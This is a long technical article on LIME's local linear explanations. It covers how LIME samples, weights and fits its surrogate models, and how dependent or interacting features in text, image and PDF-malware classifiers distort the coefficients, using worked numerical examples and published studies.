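# LIME's local linear explanations and the problem of dependent features in text, sequence and security classifiers

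## What a LIME explanation is, and what feature dependence means

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier, such as the decision that a particular file is malware. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights in that linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Because it needs only a classifier's outputs, researchers have since applied it to medical records and security software as well as to text and images.

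In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using single words as features. The posts came from 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier labeled 94% of posts outside the training set correctly, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data, which also held in the test posts because they came from the same collection.

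On a new set of web pages, 819 for each class, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% (guessing would give 50%). Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version after removing many of the suspect words by hand. It scored lower on the newsgroup test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier when they saw explanations from both side by side.

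The suspect words "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" all come from one message header, "NNTP-Posting-Host". Scikit-learn's documentation page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* warns that classifiers overfit to message headers, including this one. A post with one of the three words will usually have the other two, so together they amount to roughly one piece of evidence, but LIME gives each its own weight. Much of the criticism of LIME concerns cases like this one.

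### Scores, coefficients and attributions

A classifier's score for an input x, written f(x), is usually its estimated probability that x belongs to a given class. A black box is a classifier that one can query for scores but whose parameters one cannot see. LIME treats every classifier as a black box, even when its parameters are available. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* that an outside auditor of a proprietary malware detector may have no alternative.

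Feature attribution means giving each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For most classifiers there are several competing ways to do this. Linear models are the easy case, and Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, set out the standard definition. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

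f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_D x_D

To explain a linear model's score for an input x, we compare it with the score for a baseline input x̃. Feature i contributes βᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. In LIME's linear model, each feature equals 1 if a word is still in the text and 0 if it has been removed. If x is the full text and x̃ is the empty text, xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is 1 for every word, so each word's contribution equals its coefficient. LIME can therefore present a list of coefficients as an explanation.

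In their introductory post *LIME*, the developers use LIME's weights to predict how a newsgroup message's score will change when two words are removed. The classifier is a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), and it gives the message an atheism score of 0.57. "Host" has a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12, so without both words the score should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The developers report that the actual score is close to that. Simple addition worked for this one message, which they chose as an illustration, even though the two words come from the same header. It could have failed if the forest had needed only one of the words to recognise the header, because deleting either alone would then have changed the score little and deleting both would have changed it a lot.

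Fitting a linear model usually means choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared differences between its outputs and the target values. Ridge regression also penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them all towards zero. Lasso regression penalises their absolute values instead, which sets many of them to exactly zero and leaves few features in the model.

### Statistical dependence and interaction

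The literature uses "feature dependence" for two different things, and the difference matters for everything that people say against LIME.

Two features are statistically dependent in a dataset when the value of one carries information about the value of the other. For example, *PDF Stream Objects* (Stevens, 2008) describes a block of embedded data in a PDF file as a short dictionary, the keyword "stream", the bytes and the keyword "endstream". A well-formed file that contains the first keyword therefore contains the second. In one large PDF that Stevens (2013), in *PDFiD*, ran through his keyword counter, each occurs 1,897 times. Warnecke and colleagues tested explanation methods on Mimicus+, a neural network that detects malicious PDFs from 135 features. Those features include the counts of "stream" and "endstream", each of which nearly determines the other.

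Mimicus+ has another such pair in its two counts of JavaScript elements, count_js and count_javascript. In the data of Warnecke and colleagues, 83.4% of malicious files have the first and 88.0% have the second, against 5.2% and 6.0% of benign files. These percentages are enough to show that the two features are dependent. The set has 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, so if the features were independent across the whole set, about 21% of files would have both. But 83.4 and 88.0 add up to 171.4, so at least 71.4% of the malicious files must have both, which is at least 35.7% of the whole set.

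Interaction is a property of the classifier in which the effect of one feature on the score changes with the value of another. Suppose a classifier scores reviews for positive sentiment. A review with neither "good" nor "not" scores 0.5. With "good" alone it scores 0.8, with "not" alone 0.4, and with both, as in "not good", 0.2. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.3 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.2 when "not" is present, so no single coefficient for "good" can be right in both cases. Butler and colleagues state that interaction has nothing to do with correlation between the input features. They also warn that a list of attributions doesn't reveal interaction, because it still gives a number for every feature, and the numbers look the same as they would for a classifier that only adds up the features' separate effects.

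Statistical dependence between features and interaction between them in a classifier can each occur without the other. A classifier that only adds up its features has no interactions, however often "stream" and "endstream" appear together in the files it scores. If someone writes test reviews by tossing one coin to decide whether to include "good" and another to decide whether to include "not", the two words are independent in those reviews, but they can still interact in a classifier that treats "not good" as a complaint.

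König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give a formula that separates interaction from dependence. The quantity to predict is Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance β. The interaction is set by c and the dependence by β. One can then calculate what share of the variation in Y the best possible predictor explains from one feature alone, and what share it explains from both.

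| Interaction (c) | Dependence (β) | Explained by either feature alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| √6 | 0 | 12.5% | 100% |
| √6 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

König and colleagues give the case with neither dependence nor interaction and the case with both; the other two follow from the same formula. With dependence alone, each feature can partly stand in for the other, so the individual shares add up to more than the whole. With interaction alone, each feature is nearly useless without the other. When both are present at these strengths, their effects cancel, and the shares are the same as with neither. The example concerns importance scores for a whole dataset, whereas LIME explains single predictions, but in LIME too, one number per feature can hide both dependence and interaction.

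Authors sometimes confuse statistical dependence between features with interaction between features in the model. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, object that LIME ignores collinearity, which is linear statistical dependence. They add that LIME cannot account for "non-linear dependencies among features" because its local model is linear. But a linear model only restricts how features relate to the score, not how they relate to each other. The word "independent" is also ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe an assumption behind many explanation methods, that different parts of an input contribute independently to the model's reasoning. This assumption rules out interaction between the parts but leaves open whether they tend to occur together.

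### Off-distribution inputs

Dependence between features can hide whether a classifier relies on an interaction between them. If two features, each 0 or 1, always take the same value in real files, a classifier that computes 0.1 + 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, with no interaction, agrees on every real file with one that computes 0.1 + 0.8x₁x₂, where the features matter only in combination. Both give 0.9 when the features are present and 0.1 when they are absent. They differ only when one feature is present without the other, where the first gives 0.5 and the second 0.1. Real files never have this combination, but a method that deletes features one at a time creates it.

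An input of this kind is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the classifier's training data. A sentence with half its words deleted is another example. The classifier still returns a score, but nothing in training pushed that score towards a sensible value. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) gives an example from images. Painting a uniform colour over the sky in a photograph can make the picture so unlike a normal photograph that the prediction changes drastically, even if the sky was irrelevant to the original prediction. The sky then wrongly appears important.

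How far an altered input lies from the training distribution depends on both the alteration and the classifier. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses accuracy on altered inputs as a rough measure of this distance. By that measure, the same alterations are much less out-of-distribution for classifiers trained on such inputs. Statistical dependence between features makes out-of-distribution inputs harder to avoid. Changing one feature leaves an ordinary input if the features vary independently, but not if that feature always occurs with another.

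### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the classifier does, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person thinks the reasons should be. An explanation can have one without the other. The newsgroup explanation has almost no plausibility, since nobody thinks that "Posting" is a reason to call a text atheist. It appears to have high fidelity, and the drop in accuracy to 57.3% on web pages is consistent with this, although the drop cannot confirm the exact weight of any single word. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for fidelity only near the input being explained, because a feature that matters in one post may not matter across the whole collection.

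Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its fidelity, which they mostly call "faithfulness". They keep "fidelity" for how closely an explanation that is itself a model reproduces the original model's decisions. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about the model's reasoning. Human approval and human performance are therefore not tests of fidelity. Neither is agreement with passages that human annotators marked as important, which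 *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists among the common measures of plausibility.

Fidelity is easiest to test when the features a classifier uses are known in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction used at most ten features, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This check isn't possible for complex classifiers, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words to see whether the prediction changes. Deleting words also produces off-distribution inputs, however. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between models or tasks.

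Salih and colleagues argue that LIME treats features as independent. Each of its coefficients describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, which they consider unrealistic for features that change together. Warnecke and colleagues still recommend LIME to security analysts who can only query a classifier. The dispute is over how much of LIME's error on text, code and malware comes from dependence between features.

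## How LIME fits a linear model around one prediction

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a linear regression to altered copies of the input and the classifier's scores for them. Copies that resemble the original get more weight in the fit. The linear model is called the surrogate because it stands in for the classifier near this input.

### From one input to a weighted dataset

LIME splits the input into readable pieces, which may differ from the features the classifier uses. A neural network may represent each word as several hundred numbers that a person can't interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the input a second time with interpretable features, variables that equal 1 if a piece is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original input is always a row of ones. For text, the pieces are the distinct words. For images, they are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring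 pixels), which LIME greys out instead of removing.

The choice of pieces limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is in every patch, so no list of patches can explain the prediction. In text, the pieces depend on where LIME splits the string. According to the package's reference pages, LIME splits by default at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so the three parts of "NNTP-Posting-Host" get separate coefficients.

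LIME then creates perturbed samples, which are altered copies of the input. It picks a random number of pieces to keep, then picks that many pieces at random. It represents each sample as a row of zeros and ones for the regression, and rebuilds it as a text or image because the classifier accepts only that form. For the review "good plot", the row (1, 0) becomes the one-word text "good".

The classifier returns a score for each rebuilt text. If there are several classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each. The running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples, but about 10 minutes to explain each prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network.

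Finally, LIME gives each perturbed sample a weight that falls with its distance from the original. The samples and their weights form the neighbourhood. A bandwidth setting controls how fast the weights fall. If it is small, only near-copies of the original have any influence, and if it is very large, all samples count equally.

### The objective

Write x for the original input, z for a perturbed sample, z′ for its row of zeros and ones, and π(z) for its weight. The classifier's score is f(z) and the surrogate's output is g(z′). LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

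Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all perturbed samples. The first part is the weighted squared loss, which is large if the surrogate misses the classifier's scores on samples that resemble the original. The second part, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity otherwise, so it works as a hard limit on the number of words in the explanation. Their framework also allows other surrogates, such as small decision trees with a limit on depth, but they use linear models throughout.

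The exact solution would require comparing every possible set of K words. For a text with 100 distinct words and K = 10, there are about 17 trillion such sets. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. It starts a Lasso regression with a penalty so heavy that every coefficient is zero, then reduces the penalty until K words have nonzero coefficients. It then discards the Lasso coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones for the same K words by least squares.

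### A fit by hand

A two-word review is small enough to work through completely. Suppose the classifier gives "good plot" and its three reduced copies the scores below, and all four rows have equal weight.

| Text | good | plot | Classifier's score | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good plot | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| plot | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
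| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With one row for each combination, the least-squares coefficient of a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "good" this is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4, and for "plot" it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The model also needs an intercept, a constant that equals the surrogate's output for the empty text, and here it is 0.4. (The formula in the 2016 paper has no intercept, but the library fits one.)

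The surrogate matches all four scores exactly because the scores are additive. Each word adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, 0.4 for "good" and 0.1 for "plot". The weights don't affect the coefficients here because an exact fit has zero error under any weights. If the two words interacted, a model with two coefficients and an intercept could not match all four scores.

### The text version in the library

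The 2016 paper leaves several details open, and most people who use LIME run the software library that its first author maintains. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the library did by default in October 2020. For a text with d distinct words, it repeats the following 5,000 times:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, each with equal probability.
2. Choose s of the distinct words at random.
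3. Delete every occurrence of those words, and get the classifier's score for what remains.

By default, when LIME removes a word such as "good" from a text, it removes every occurrence at once. The LIME package has an option that treats each position in the text as a separate feature and replaces a removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". Its documentation recommends this option only for classifiers that use word order. Many classifiers do, but users have to know to change the setting.

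Because s is equally likely to take any value up to d, most perturbed samples differ greatly from the original. In a text with 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 5,000 samples lack exactly one word, while about half lack at least 50. LIME relies on the weights to make the fit local.

### How local the weights are

The weight of a perturbed sample in the text version is

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

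where D is the cosine distance between the sample's row of zeros and ones and the original row of ones, and ν is the bandwidth. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. For a row with s of its d ones changed to zeros, it comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d). The default bandwidth is 0.25, so 2ν² is 0.125. If LIME deletes one word of a ten-word text, the distance is 1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.051 and the weight is exp(−0.0026/0.125) ≈ 0.98. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

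| Distinct words deleted (of 10) | Cosine distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

A copy with half its words deleted still counts about half as much as one that lacks a single word. Because all ten deletion counts are equally common among the samples, copies that lack one word carry about 22% of the total weight in the surrogate's fit, and copies that lack five or more carry about 25%. The samples that LIME treats as local therefore include texts that nobody would write.

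Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on how many words LIME deletes, not on which ones, so a copy that has lost "the" is as close to the original as a copy that has lost "not". More precisely, the weight depends on the share of distinct words deleted. A 200-word text that has lost 100 words also gets a weight of 0.50. The neighbourhood of a long text therefore includes copies with far more words deleted than the neighbourhood of a short text does.

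Two differences in notation can mislead anyone who compares the paper with the software. Ribeiro and colleagues write the weight as exp(−D²/σ²), without the factor of 2. Under that formula, with σ set to 0.25, a text with half its words deleted would get a weight of only 0.25. The LIME package's documentation gives the default bandwidth for text as 25, because the code multiplies cosine distances by 100. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they found a word whose coefficient changes sign when the bandwidth changes.

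### The regression and the list of words

By default, LIME's library now selects words with one of two procedures instead of K-Lasso, which remains available as an option. For explanations of up to six words, it adds words one at a time, each time taking the word that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, including the default length of ten, it fits a ridge regression to all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. In both cases, it then fits a ridge regression to the selected words to produce the final coefficients.

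The final ridge regression has a penalty of 1, which has little effect with 5,000 samples. In the four-row "good plot" example, this penalty would halve both coefficients, to 0.2 and 0.05. If each row occurred 1,250 times, the penalty would shrink the coefficients by less than 0.1%. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore ignore it in their analysis.

The library sorts the words by the absolute size of their coefficients and displays the coefficients with their signs. A positive coefficient means the word raises the score for the class being explained. The code also returns R², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested giving users such an estimate, since a linear surrogate may fit badly if the classifier is very non-linear even near the input. A high R² does not show that the surrogate matches the classifier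 on ordinary texts, because LIME calculates it on the same partly deleted copies that it used for the fit.

### The version for tables of numbers

Security classifiers, like Mimicus+, often take a fixed list of numbers as input. LIME has a separate version for such tabular data, in which "present" and "absent" mean something different. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how this version handles continuous features by default.

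The tabular version needs training data to divide each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. An interpretable feature equals 1 if a sample's value falls in the same bin as the value in the input being explained, and 0 otherwise. The user therefore sees statements about ranges, for example that a value between 1.5 and 7.8 raised the score.

To create a perturbed sample, LIME samples each feature separately. It picks one of the feature's four bins at random, then draws a value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even if two features are highly correlated in the training data, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". LIME's developers knew of this limitation and included better sampling for tabular data in the repository's list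 of planned improvements, with "some form of conditional sampling" as one possibility.

In the earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) defend a rough sampling scheme. They argue that the samples are meant to explore how the classifier's score varies around the input, so following the distribution of the data is not so important. This is reasonable for a linear classifier, which responds to a feature in the same way everywhere, but less convincing for a classifier whose scores on impossible combinations of values are largely unrelated to its scores on real ones.

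The tabular weights use the same exponential formula as the text weights, but with Euclidean distance and a different bandwidth. The squared distance is the number of features whose bin differs from the original's. The LIME package's documentation gives the default bandwidth as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which matches the line of source code reproduced in Snyk's *How to use lime*, a page of code examples. The two theoretical papers give other values for d features: √(0.75d) in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and 0.75d in *Explaining the Explainer*.

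With the rule in the code, ten features give a bandwidth of about 2.37. A sample with one feature in a different bin has a weight of 0.91, and a sample with all ten in different bins has a weight of 0.41. The two formulas in the papers would raise the 0.41 to 0.51 and 0.91. In the text version, a copy with every word removed has a weight of 0.0003. The tabular neighbourhood is thus hardly local by default, since LIME draws samples from the whole range of the training data and gives the most distant ones almost half the weight of the nearest.

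| | Text | Tabular |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature equals 1 if | the word is still in the text | the value is in the same quarter of the data as the original |
| How LIME draws a sample | a random number of words, then a random set of that size | a random bin for each feature, then a value within it |
| Distance | cosine | Euclidean |
| Default bandwidth | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of features) |
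| Weight if half the features change | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight if all the features change | 0.0003 | 0.41 |
| Default number of samples | 5,000 | 5,000 |

### What the coefficients settle on

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different coefficients. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values, for which Garreau, von Luxburg and Mardaoui derived formulas. Readers can use these formulas to work out what a LIME coefficient measures without running LIME. The formulas leave out LIME's feature selection step, so they describe a surrogate that uses every word or feature.

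The tabular formula is simple if the bandwidth is so large that all samples count equally. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficient of feature j is then

p/(p − 1) · (average score with feature j in its original bin − average score over all samples)

where p is the number of bins. A little algebra turns this into the average score with the feature in its original bin minus the average score with the feature in any other bin. It is the same difference of averages as in the "good plot" example.

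Even for a linear classifier, this difference is not the classifier's coefficient. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 and is spread evenly between 0 and 4, so its four bins have averages of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If the input's value is in the top bin, LIME compares 3.5 with an average of 1.5 elsewhere and reports +2. If the value is in the second bin, LIME compares 1.5 with about 2.17 and reports about −0.67. Both are correct comparisons of the input's bin with the other three, but a user who reads −0.67 as "this feature lowers the score" has misunderstood the classifier.

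The formula also implies that features the classifier ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Two inputs whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the classifier scores them differently. Garreau and von Luxburg found artifacts that can mislead users when the classifier divides the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

*Explaining the Explainer* had already analyzed a simplified tabular version of LIME with a linear classifier. Garreau and von Luxburg proved there that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the rate at which the score changes with the feature. But the proportionality factor depends on LIME's settings, and some settings make an important feature disappear from the explanation. They also showed that the surrogate's error generally stays above zero no matter how many samples LIME draws, because a variable that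 only records whether a value is in a bin stays constant within the bin while the score changes linearly.

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge to values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth ν. They acknowledge that their theorem requires an enormous number of samples. That number contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is exp(160), or about 10⁶⁹, at the default bandwidth of 0.25. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a run with 5,000 samples. The support for applying the formulas to real runs comes from experiments, in which they ran LIME 100 times with default settings on texts of 29 and 35 distinct words and found that the coefficients agreed well with the predicted values.

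In a long text with equal weights, the coefficient of a word comes to approximately

3 · (average score of the copies that keep the word − the same average for a typical word of the text)

The factor of 3 follows from the way LIME deletes words. Each word remains in about half of the copies. But a copy that has kept one word has probably lost few words overall, so the probability that it has also kept any other given word is about two thirds. Suppose "good" adds 0.3 to the score. Copies that contain "good" get the full 0.3, while copies that contain some other given word get two thirds of it on average, or 0.2. The difference is 0.1, and multiplying by 3 restores the 0.3.

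LIME's deletions are therefore not statistically independent, although critics often describe them as independent. But the dependence is the same for every pair of words in the text, so "not" and "good" are no more likely to both be kept than "good" and "Tuesday", regardless of how often each pair appears together in real reviews.

### Explanations add up when classifiers do

A LIME explanation is linear in the classifier, meaning that if a classifier's score is the sum of two simpler scores, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. In the "good plot" example, the coefficient of "good" was half the sum of the first two scores minus half the sum of the last two. These multipliers depend on which words each copy keeps and on the weights, not on the classifier. The same is true of any weighted least squares regression, so when two columns of scores are added, their coefficients add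 too.

This additive property lets one explain a large classifier through its parts. A random forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, so the forest's explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, up to sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed the property in an experiment with two random forests. If LIME first selects a few words, the property no longer holds exactly, because LIME may select different words for the whole classifier than for its parts.

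Linearity also makes it possible to check LIME on classifiers that people already understand. Mardaoui and Garreau take a classifier that is linear in TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection as a whole. The library's standard version of TF-IDF scales the values so that their squares add up to 1 for each text. The correct contribution of a word is its TF-IDF value times its coefficient in the classifier, and LIME returns about 1.36 times this amount for every word.

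The ranking and the relative sizes are therefore right. The extra factor arises because deleting some words raises the scaled values of those that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau derived 1.36 from approximations that assume a very large bandwidth, and were surprised that it also fitted their experiments at the default bandwidth. The result applies to classifiers whose score is itself linear. The probability from logistic regression is not, because the model passes a linear sum through an S-shaped curve, so a word's effect on the probability depends on the rest of the text.

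Their other test case is a small decision tree. It returns 1 if the text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. With each word's variable equal to 1 if the word is present, one can write the tree as

food + about · everything − food · about · everything

LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, so they can be computed for each product separately and then combined. For a product of p words in a long text, with equal weights, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau give each word in the product a coefficient of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) and all other words a coefficient close to zero. This coefficient is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each word of a pair and 0.3 for each word of a triple. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

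Mardaoui and Garreau consider this satisfactory, and LIME does find all three words that the tree uses, ignore the rest and put "food" first. But a word's coefficient can be quite different from its effect in the text that the user submitted, because LIME averages the effect over many partly deleted texts. In a review that contains all three words, deleting "about" alone changes nothing, because "food" is enough for the tree to return 1. The coefficient of 0.2 for "about" comes from perturbed samples in which "food" has also been deleted.

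## Where LIME treats features as independent

Ribeiro and colleagues do not state in the method section of their 2016 paper that features must be independent. They write there that they want to minimise the surrogate's error "without making any assumptions about f", the classifier. Later authors attributed an independence assumption to LIME but disagree on which part of the algorithm contains it.

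*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a rival explanation method for security software and states that LIME and similar methods assume independent features. Its main example is the recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward from earlier elements. The paper says such a network violates the assumption because it "explicitly models the dependencies of sequential data". This wording covers both statistical dependence in the data, where some bytes of a program usually follow others, and interaction in the classifier, where the network scores a byte differently depending on the bytes before it.

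Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, trace LIME's assumption that features are independent to its linear surrogate. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trace it to the way LIME draws its samples, and Salih and colleagues to the way people read the coefficients. LIME doesn't strictly assume independence anywhere, since least squares also works on dependent columns, but treating features as independent at each of these three points leads to a different kind of error.

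### The sampler

LIME does not account for which features tend to occur together. Its text version deletes words at random, and its tabular version draws each column separately. For a categorical column, it draws each value in proportion to its frequency in that column, according to the LIME tutorial *Tutorial H2O continuous and cat*. For images, LIME replaces each patch independently with probability one half, as *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes.

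The two JavaScript counts in Warnecke and colleagues' PDF data show how much this can matter. Of all the files, malicious and benign, 44.3% have the first count and 47.0% have the second. If LIME recorded each count only as present or absent and drew the two independently at these rates, 49.7% of its samples would have exactly one of them. The published percentages imply that the share in the real files is between 2.7% and 19.9%.

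The weights don't correct for this, because they depend only on how many features LIME has changed. LIME therefore treats a sample that has lost one JavaScript count as closer to the original than a sample that has lost both, although the sample that has lost both looks more like a real file. With ten features and the default bandwidth, the less realistic sample gets a slightly higher weight, 0.91 compared with 0.84.

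Unrealistic samples are harmless if the classifier only adds up its features, because each feature then has the same effect whatever the other features are. They matter for classifiers whose features interact, and the surrogate causes a second problem for those classifiers.

### The surrogate

LIME's linear model has one coefficient per feature and no term for two features together. For example, a classifier might score the text "not good" for positive sentiment. As in the earlier "good plot" example, all four rows have equal weight.

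| Text | not | good | Classifier's score | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.25 |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.75 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The average score is 0.2 with "not" and 0.7 without it, so "not" gets a weight of −0.5. The average score is 0.5 with "good" and 0.4 without it, so "good" gets a weight of +0.1. The intercept is 0.65.

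For the submitted text, "not good", the surrogate returns 0.25 where the classifier returns 0.1. The sign of the second coefficient is a more serious error. The coefficient of +0.1 implies that "good" raises the score, but adding "good" to "not" lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1. The coefficient is the average of two effects of "good", −0.2 when "not" is present and +0.4 when it is absent, and only the first applies to this text.

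One more term would make the fit exact:

0.5 + 0.4 · good − 0.2 · not − 0.6 · good · not

The surrogate can't represent the last part, so it misses every score by the same amount, 0.15, which is a quarter of 0.6. Its R² is still 0.74, so a user who checked the fit would have little reason to suspect that a sign is wrong.

LIME's real weights would change these figures. In the text version, the full text has a weight of 1, each one-word copy about 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. With these weights, the empty text would barely affect the surrogate, and "good" would get about −0.2, which is its actual effect beside "not". But this happens only because deleting both words leaves the text empty. If the same two words alone determined the score of a long review in the same way, the formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau would again give −0.5 for "not" and +0.1 for "good" with equal weights, but about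 −0.58 and +0.02 with the default bandwidth. "Good" would then look irrelevant, although deleting it from the review would raise the score by 0.2.

*Can I trust you more?* (2018) measures how much interaction terms improve LIME's fit to a neural network trained on sentiment. For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", LIME's linear surrogate had an R² of 0.621. Adding a term for "not" and "bad" together raised this to 0.751, and adding another for "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 0.916. These figures come from a single sentence, but the linear surrogate had an even lower R², 0.519, for another sentence in the same set, "a very average science fiction film".

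Features can also interact by being redundant. Sokol and Flach explain a photograph that an image classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME divides it into 11 patches and gives the two most important ones, which are adjacent, coefficients of 0.41 and 0.33. With only the first visible, the probability is already 77%. Uncovering the second raises it to 81%, a gain of 4 points where the coefficient suggests 33. Sokol and Flach attribute this to strong dependence between adjacent patches. The experiment directly demonstrates interaction, since the second patch matters less once the first is visible. Dependence between neighbouring patches may explain why the network learned to need only one of them.

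LIME's developers proposed if–then rules as an alternative to the linear surrogate in the same year they introduced LIME. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) reports that the rules outperformed LIME's linear explanations in simulated experiments.

### How people read a coefficient

A LIME coefficient describes a change in one feature with the others fixed, which Salih and colleagues find unrealistic. They trained classifiers to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten variables for 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Most of the variables, including body mass index and high cholesterol, are collinear, so they tend to change together.

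A patient who reads the coefficient for body mass index as a forecast of what losing weight would do has misread it, because cholesterol might well change too. The coefficient is about a different event, in which someone edits the entry for body mass index and submits the record to the classifier again. That is always possible, however strongly the two variables are correlated in real patients. (LIME's coefficient also averages over many altered records, so it is only a rough guide even to this.)

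Whether it is a mistake to hold the other features fixed therefore depends on whether the question is about the patient or the program. Much of the disagreement over LIME and dependent features comes from this ambiguity, which is easiest to see with classifiers that give the same outputs on real data.

### Four classifiers that agree on every real file

Suppose every PDF file in a collection contains either both of the keywords "stream" and "endstream" or neither. Four malware classifiers use the keywords in different ways, but all return 0.9 for a file with both and 0.1 for a file with neither. The last two columns give LIME's coefficients when the four combinations of keywords have equal weight.

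| Classifier's formula | LIME: stream | LIME: endstream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.8 · stream | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 + 0.8 · endstream | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 + 0.4 · stream + 0.4 · endstream | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 + 0.8 · stream · endstream | 0.4 | 0.4 |

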